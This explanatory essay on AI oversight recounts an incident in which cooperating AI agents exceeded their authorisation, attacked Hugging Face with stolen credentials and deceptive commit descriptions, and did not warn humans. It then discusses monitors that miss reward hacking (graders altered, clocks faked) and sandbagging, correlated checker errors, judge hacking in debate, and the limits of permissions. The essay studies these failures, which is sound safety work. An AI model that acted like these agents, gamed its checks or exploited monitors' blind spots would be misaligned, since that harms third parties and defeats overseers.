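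An agent's transcript includes the messages it read, but not another agent's reasons for writing them. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. To learn why the second agent set that deadline, an investigator would have to find and read its transcript too.

Agents sometimes restrained each other. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

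Some agents ran experiments because the results might help other agents, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think this helped the group reach milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. A developer that tested only single agents would have underestimated what the group could do.

Some agents also had far more influence than others. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Random sampling can easily miss the one agent that is organising the rest. Someone who read 30 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had only about a 2 percent chance of reading PHASEONE's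 own.

The agents' reasons for joining the attack varied. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could give each agent several motives. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records, 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, an accurate explanation of one agent's decision would only partly explain the decisions of many others.

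Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, they can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The Hugging Face incident started in a setting that should have been easier to control, because one company ran all the agents on the message board. People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

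In early July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders who handled it didn't know about the board or how much the communication mattered. Their repairs happened to erase the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new one by the next day.

### How three researchers investigated it

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

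If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. Three people reading for 12 hours a day would have read about a third of one percent of them in six days.

More than a million of the message board's entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and only about 63,000 were ordinary messages. If the three researchers had split these up and spent ten seconds on each message, they could have read them all in about 58 hours apiece. But the messages were full of abbreviations and hard to understand without knowing what the sender had been doing. At first, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit, when they had enough transcripts to trace messages to their senders.

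They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed agents of their own. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, eventually to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, one pass through 1.3 billion tokens would take a little over three minutes.

The researchers searched the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour. In each search, the model read every transcript in sections and listed the most relevant entries, with an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up what it found. The researchers checked some of the original passages themselves.

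When a search returned only a few results, people could check them all. One search looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten examples. The researchers judged three to six of them to be real, and none of those agents warned anyone.

Other searches returned far more than the researchers could check. In total, the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours just to read it once. The researchers didn't have time to read much of the analysis from two searches about how the agents organised joint work, although this was one of the main things they wanted to study. Greenblatt later called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

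### Estimating how much was missing

The researchers couldn't collect the transcripts themselves, so they needed a way to tell whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant ones. They took 100 random messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six it found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because part of that agent's transcript was missing. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

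They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 percent of it. The first figure is reasonable for a random sample of 100 messages. If 5 percent of all messages had come from agents outside the data, a sample that size would include one or none of them only about 4 percent of the time. The second figure is less certain, because finding 93 of the 100 messages in the transcripts is also consistent with a true share of about 87 percent.

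An earlier version of this test had led OpenAI to collect a much more complete set of transcripts. On their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They sampled 100 messages and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of these to an agent in their data. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then built the new set by searching for agents that had used the board.

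The test samples messages from the main board, so it can't detect an agent that read the board but never posted, or one that communicated only in other places. The researchers found some communication elsewhere, but their searches suggested that it was a small minority. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and the researchers couldn't rule out subtler changes.

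### Working out the order of events

To show that one agent influenced another, an investigator has to know which acted first. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the individual times with the time and computing power available.

The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 14:10.

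They tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from the times around it and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent within five minutes, but one was wrong by about nine hours. These tests probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because the known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

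A timing error of a few minutes can hide who copied whom, even though it makes little difference to a history of the whole week. On 10 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages. Another agent had tried the same thing about five hours earlier, but the researchers think the later agent came up with the idea independently. Later that day, a third agent looked at a directory of this kind seven minutes after its owner had created it, and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Without that note, the timing would have been only weak evidence of copying.

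### The limits of relying on AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the AI agents' analysis. One of their three reasons for caution about the results is that they probably didn't catch every error. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

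They also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face project. Sol's account didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

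Finally, Sol might have misled the researchers deliberately. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running Sol, so the researchers were asking it to report on conduct that copies of it had taken part in. They saw no specific case of Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Cotra told Axios that they don't believe Sol deceived them, but can't confirm this.

Even if Sol is an honest analyst, it may accept an excuse in another agent's transcript that it tends to accept when it acts itself. Running more copies of Sol would not help much, because they would tend to make the same errors. An unrelated model might notice things that Sol misses, though the evidence on errors shared between models suggests that it would miss some of the same things.

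Despite these problems, the researchers say that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Realistically, they would have had to read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts or take much longer. The three researchers spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, plus some time writing and editing elsewhere. For comparison, six people spent about four person-months reviewing one published argument that a model was safe, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

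### The limits that OpenAI set

Some of the gaps in the investigation were unrelated to scale. OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

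After the incident, OpenAI shut down and restricted access to the internal research model that made up about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers therefore couldn't replay the situation with one detail changed, as AISI did with Mythos 5, and had to infer causes from records of the incident. A replay would also have been harder here, because a small change to one agent's message could alter what hundreds of others did next.

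OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, and say they stand by their conclusions.

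OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but also has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but readers can't check the wording.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. This is plausible because the company also found that severe cases became more common during one of the research model's training runs. To test the explanation, someone would have to train a similar model without the teamwork and see whether it still looked for other agents to talk to. Outsiders can't do this from transcripts alone, because they would need OpenAI's training data and methods.

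## Using AI systems to check AI systems

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack gave most of the reading to AI agents because they could not have done it themselves in time. Developers who run agents every day have the same problem and also use AI models to check other models. The checking model can flag suspicious runs, point out errors to a person, or argue against another model in front of a judge. This reduces how much people have to read or know, but only if the checking model is good enough and doesn't share the faults it is looking for.

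### Monitors that flag suspect runs

A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's runs and flags the suspect ones. METR (2025) describes a simple kind that it uses in its own tests:

1. Software splits the transcript into sections and puts the run's first five messages at the start of each, so that the monitor knows what the task was.
2. The monitor reads the sections and gives a score from 0 to 10 for misbehaviour, with a reason.
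3. If the score is above a chosen threshold, a person reads the run and decides what happened.

This works only if the misbehaviour leaves some trace in the transcript and the monitor both recognises and reports it.

To measure how often monitors succeed, METR needed runs for which it already knew whether the agent had misbehaved. It collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The labels cover two main kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that grades the work. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability from testers.

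METR compared monitors at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, meaning they wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless runs. The best caught 87 percent of reward hacking and 78 percent of sandbagging. A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80 percent of sandbagging.

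Every model flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3, while trying to build a system for solving programming problems, altered the grading function so that every submission would pass. In METR's original test, a weaker monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, had missed something almost as blatant. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor gave the run a score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

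Monitors seem to have got better at spotting reward hacking in that year, but hardly any better at spotting sandbagging. A likely reason is that an agent has to do something to cheat, but can sandbag just by giving a worse answer. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the monitors caught about as much reward hacking as before but less sandbagging. Sandbagging will therefore become harder to catch if models write down less of their reasoning. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch it, and suggests that testers may have to compare a model's results across many tasks.

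Even the 80 percent figure may be optimistic. METR found no severe sandbagging that had occurred naturally, so it told a model to sabotage its tasks and had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the reasoning. The sabotage is obvious in many of the resulting transcripts. In one, the agent's plan for looking like a weaker model includes "Make some reasoning errors". A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer clues.

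Some models also refuse to act as monitors. Hall and Thompson tried to include Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but neither would label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that different instructions would have solved this, but kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

### When bad runs are rare

METR chose a false-positive rate of 5 percent because its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At the same rate, a company with many more runs would get more false alarms than its staff could handle. Suppose its agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor would miss 20 bad runs and raise 80 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 600 would be real. At ten minutes each, reading all the alarms would take one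 person more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

In general, if a share *p* of runs is bad, and the monitor flags a share *d* of bad runs and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When bad runs are very rare (small *p*), lowering the false-alarm rate *f* helps much more than raising the detection rate *d*. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad runs, it would still raise 50,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless run in 12,500.

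Showing that a monitor is this good would be hard. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 of METR's transcripts were harmless. If a monitor flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by the same rule a team uses to decide how many runs to read. That would mean about 3,000 false alarms in a million runs.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more bad runs. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so adjusting the threshold gives a developer only coarse control over this tradeoff.

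Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but look extremely useful for estimating how common it is. One way to make such an estimate is to correct the share of runs that the monitor flags, *q*, for its known error rates:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the monitor in the example flagged 12.5 percent of runs, the true share of bad runs would be 7.5 / 75, or 10 percent. But the estimate is useless for very rare behaviour. If 100 runs in a million were bad, and the company believed the false-positive rate was 5 percent when it was really 5.1 percent, it would estimate about 1,400 bad runs.

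### Adding a second monitor

A company can have a second monitor reread the runs that the first one flagged. The second monitor can be slower and more expensive because it has to read only about 50,000 runs instead of a million. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, it keeps 64 of the 80 true alarms and only about 2,500 of the false ones. People then need about 430 hours to read the remaining runs.

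Two models are unlikely to make their mistakes independently, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

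For example, if one checker is wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, both would be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, provided their errors were independent. If the less accurate checker made every mistake that the better one made, both would be wrong in 5 percent of cases, ten times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 downloadable models judge the same true and false claims. In one set of tests, which used linear probes to read the models' judgments from their activations, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table shows what those correlations would mean for the two monitors if they apply equally to catching bad runs and flagging harmless ones. The real figures for monitors could be quite different, because reading a transcript is not much like judging a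 factual claim.

| | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 49,995 | 8,346 |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 64 | 2,500 | 427 |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.26 | 68 | 14,849 | 2,486 |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.36 | 70 | 19,598 | 3,278 |
| Two monitors, correlation 1 | 80 | 49,995 | 8,346 |

Even a correlation of 0.26 between the monitors' errors leaves about six times as many false alarms as independent errors would. With a correlation of 1, the second monitor flags the same runs as the first and saves no time.

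A company that cares more about missed bad runs could send a run to a person if either monitor flags it. Both monitors would then have to read every run. If their errors were independent, they would miss 4 of the 100 bad runs but raise about 97,500 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.36 they would miss about 10, and with a correlation of 1 they would miss 20, the same as a single monitor. Shared misses are more dangerous than shared false alarms because a false alarm wastes ten minutes, while nobody reads a bad run that both monitors pass.

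Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing monitors from different companies helps only a little. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, partly because some models were much more accurate than others.

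Their results suggest that developers should care more about a checker's accuracy than about which company made it. Correlation matters more in the million-run example because each monitor's false alarms are rarer than the errors in their tests. But even there, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes only about a quarter of the remaining false alarms.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

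AI models also grade other models' work, both in tests and in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected by chance. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to them. Earlier studies had shown that models favour their own answers.

The same paper found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem because people rely more on AI judges when they have trouble finding a model's mistakes themselves, which is also when the judge is more likely to share those mistakes.

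Adding judges doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for correlated copies, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges.

Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key, which a company rarely has for its agents' everyday work. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the company can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

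Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim. The check reveals these 6 contradictions, so the company knows that the models share errors on at least 6 percent of the pairs. The check cannot detect the other 4, where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as correct ones. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself could pass this check almost perfectly and still be wrong just as often.

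### Critics that point out errors

A critic reads a piece of work and tells a person what is wrong with it. The person checks each criticism and decides whether to reject or correct the work. This relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. In the tax example, Anna had no way to notice that the agent had left out a deadline. If a critic told her that she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale, she could look up the rule and count the months.

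An AI critic is much less useful when only an expert could tell whether its criticism is right. It can also report faults that don't exist, or miss important ones and leave the person checking the work more confident in it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI, although the critics sometimes made up problems. One of those studies found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams of people and AI systems have sometimes outperformed either alone, but that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

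Elasky and colleagues tested critics using a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In some trials, a critic then said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike in some earlier studies, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

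The experiment used five pairs of models. In three of them, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. With a critic, the share of wrong answers that these judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

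The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the two critic-judge pairs where the critic didn't help, judges checked the solution themselves much less often after seeing a critique, and tended to cite the critic's opinion as evidence. This resembles automation bias in people.

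Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique, which costs less, may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and every task had an answer that a computer could check. But a company can run the same two tests on its own critic and judge before relying on them.

### Why debate might work

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. Developers can train the models by rewarding the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win because an opponent can try to expose any false claim.

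A judge could settle a question that is far too big to check directly by having two debaters narrow it down. For example, one debater might state the total of an account with 1,048,576 entries, and a challenger might think it is wrong. The debater gives a subtotal for each half of the account, and the judge checks that the two add up to the stated total. If that total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the challenger picks that half and the debater splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single entry, which the judge can compare with a receipt. The judge has then done 20 simple additions and looked at one receipt instead of more than a million.

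Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, proved a much more general result, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Here "limited" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Computer scientists believe that the answers to many of these questions have no short proof, so a debate could settle questions for which no single model could give the judge one.

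Perfect play is a demanding assumption. In the account example, the challenger may need to add up half a million entries to find out which half is wrong. Elasky and colleagues describe later work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with far more.

### Flawed arguments that are hard to refute

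The account is an easy case because the challenger can always find the faulty half by adding up the figures. In an ordinary argument, a debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake. A dishonest opponent could exploit this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which is long and complicated and contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each one independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. The whole argument has about a 37 percent chance of being sound, yet every step looks fine. A challenger who attacks any one step will almost certainly lose. If the judge instead distrusts every long argument, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes many steps to explain.

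In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a version of debate meant to reduce this problem. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims. The second model estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to identify the one faulty step.

Debate also depends on the judge getting the last small question right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards a judge's systematic errors. The paper calls this judge hacking. For example, a judge who always trusts the debater with more statistics will reward invented statistics. Many disputes also can't be settled by checking something like a receipt. Two debaters who disagree about whether a legal settlement is fair may end up disagreeing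 about how much weight to give a broken promise.

### What experiments on debate have found

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are usually in the judge's position in consultancy when they decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer. In experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

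Debate did best in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. An honest debater could then win by quoting the passage that settled the question. Results were weaker when judges could see everything the debaters saw, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. The weaker results are more worrying because experts reviewing an AI system's work often have all the evidence in front of them.

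Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a consultant instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is not a significant change.

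The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the wider topic. A judge who began below 50 percent could improve just by becoming unsure and guessing, which would account for more than half of the gain from debate. The experiments averaged about 100 people each, and if 100 people guessed, there would be about a 7 percent chance that at least 58 of them were right. The consultancy group also started closer to 50 percent, so guessing would not have helped it. The result shows that debate can shift false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that people can reliably find the truth through debate.

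When the researchers combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, which still left about a third of the answers wrong.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could have been chance. Using more AI judges did not significantly improve the groups' accuracy. In some groups of identical models that discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority had started out more confident.

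The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues describe one study in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another study, by Kenton and colleagues (2026), models trained through debate did less reward hacking than models trained in the standard way on an AI judge's ratings. Debate therefore looks like an improvement on some current training, but models can still learn to exploit a weaker judge.

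### When the gap in ability grows

A checker that works today may fail when the system it checks becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures their abilities in Elo points, the units used in chess ratings. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent against them. General ability doesn't help equally with every task, so the paper separately estimates its effect on each side's skill in each game.

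The paper studies a plan called nested scalable oversight, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a single large step works 40 percent of the time. Three smaller steps that each work 80 percent of the time would all succeed about 51 percent of the time, but five steps at 85 percent would all succeed only about 44 percent of the time. The paper calculates the best number of steps under various conditions.

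With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded in 51.7 percent of cases for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0 percent for finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4 percent for a game called Wargames. The rates were even lower for stronger systems.

These percentages come from simplified games and a mathematical model fitted to them, so they don't predict how often a company's monitors will fail. A developer can also give the overseer advantages the games may not include, such as more time, access to the other model's activations, or the power to stop a run. The more useful finding is that success depends heavily on the task, so a developer that showed its oversight worked for debates would have little reason to assume it worked for finding backdoors.

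### Judging research that has no answer key

Some companies hope to use AI systems for research on AI safety, where people would need help judging the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

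Before the discussions, the experts' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent when the experts said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. To estimate how well a person would do on these, they compared the labels with scores from experts in the other discussion pair, who agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time.

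The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of the pairs. Almost every model's score was close enough to 50 percent that guessing could explain it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The experts also discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. The test measures whether the models agree with the experts, not whether they are right, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded.

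## How the pressures combine, and what each remedy changes

When there is no proof and no AI checker is good enough, people have to read some of a system's runs themselves. The pressures on them multiply each other. A reviewer who misses half the faults has to read twice as many runs to find the same number, and if each run also takes twice as long to understand, the job takes four times as long.

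### How long it takes to find one rare fault

A simple model shows the effect. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, a reviewer who reads a faulty run recognises the fault with probability *s*, and each run takes *h* hours to understand. By the usual sampling rule, reviewers need about 3/(*ps*) runs for a 95 percent chance of catching it, which takes

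3*h* / (*ps*) hours.

If a fault occurs in 1 run in 10,000, reviewers recognise it half the time and each run takes two hours to review, they need to read about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 working years for one person.

Many people can share the reading, but they have to finish before a newer model replaces the one they are checking. If the newer model arrives after three months, each person has about 500 working hours, so the company needs 240 reviewers.

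| | *s* | *h* | Hours of reading | Time available | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 120,000 | 3 months | 240 |
| Wider expertise gap | 0.25 | 2 | 240,000 | 3 months | 480 |
| Less readable runs | 0.5 | 4 | 240,000 | 3 months | 480 |
| Faster replacement | 0.5 | 2 | 120,000 | 1½ months | 480 |
| All three | 0.25 | 4 | 480,000 | 1½ months | 1,920 |

A wider expertise gap lowers *s*, because reviewers know less about what a good run looks like. If models write down less of their reasoning, *h* rises, because reviewers have to work out more for themselves. Faster development leaves less time to finish the review. Each change alone doubles the number of reviewers needed, and together they multiply it by eight.

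The formula doesn't include the number of copies at work, but more copies mean more failures in the meantime. During the three months of reading, this fault occurs about 90 times at 10,000 runs a day and about 9,000 times at a million runs a day.

Training data matters mainly through *p*. The formula assumes that reviewers pick runs at random. If they knew that a model repeats one discredited drug trial, they could read only the runs that mention that drug, where the fault would be much more common. They rarely know about such faults in advance, because nobody has read all the training data. A poisoned model is the extreme case. If its trigger phrase never appears in the sampled runs, *p* is zero in that sample and reading those runs won't reveal the fault.

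### What the model leaves out

A value of 0.5 for *s* could mean two things. Reviewers might notice a particular fault about half the times they see it, in which case reading more runs helps as much as the formula predicts. Or they might always notice half of all kinds of fault and never notice the other half. Then their chance of catching a fault can't rise above 50 percent however much they read, and a colleague with the same training will probably miss the same faults.

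The model also treats runs as independent, although copies of the same AI system often fail together. When agents work together, a reviewer may have to read several transcripts to understand one, which raises *h*.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one measure of risk would hide important differences between the ways things can go wrong. The model here multiplies only to estimate hours of reading. Their warning would still apply to anyone who used the total to rank deployments, because a fault that leaks medical records and one that misspells a name could each take 60 years to find.

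### Limiting what a fault can do

A company can sometimes limit the cost of mistakes so much that they aren't worth finding. Suppose an agent handles a million refund requests and gets 100 of them wrong. If the company caps each refund at £50, the mistakes cost at most £5,000. Paying reviewers £30 an hour for 120,000 hours of checking would cost £3.6 million.

Narrow permissions don't change *p*, *s* or *h*, but they reduce the harm from each fault. Because copies tend to make the same mistake at the same time, a company also needs a limit on their total spending. A thousand agents that each stay within a £50 limit could still pay out £50,000 in a minute.

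Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. If the company holds every refund for a day, and its accounts staff catch 90 percent of the mistakes in that time, the £5,000 loss falls to £500. An agent that edits files can keep the old versions. But nobody can take back an email that someone has read or a password that has leaked.

Restricting an agent's permissions can make it less useful. An agent that can't run commands, for example, can't test the code it writes. A developer can often avoid this problem by letting the agent work freely on a copy of the project and asking a person to approve only the steps that affect anything outside that copy. This also keeps approval requests rare, and people seem to consider rare requests more carefully.

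Agents that get around their limits, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did, are harder to deal with. A limit has to hold against an agent that is looking for a way past it, and testing this takes considerable expertise. The testing should still be much less work than reading 60,000 runs, because testers can concentrate on one barrier.

Permissions help much less with systems that only give advice, because the person who takes the advice is the one who acts. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems that have little autonomy.

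### Work that is easier to check

Developers can also try to make each run quicker to understand. An agent could link every claim in its report to the command that produced the evidence, or split one large change into several small ones. If these steps cut *h* from two hours to half an hour and raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.8, the 60 years of reading would fall to a little over nine years.

The standard aid for code reviewers is a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Bodkin and colleagues cite Casserini and colleagues, who argue that such comparisons miss how a whole project can gradually drift as agents change it. Casserini and colleagues propose new tools to help people follow what agents have done.

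A report that is easy to read can also hide faults. If a confident summary cuts *h* to half an hour, but reviewers who rely on it recognise only one fault in ten, the total rises from 60 years to 75. A shorter report saves time overall only if *s* falls by a smaller proportion than *h*. A company can check this by planting faults.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write checkable solutions. They rewarded it for solving school mathematics problems correctly in a way that a smaller model would accept. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging its solutions. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and people got worse at judging those.

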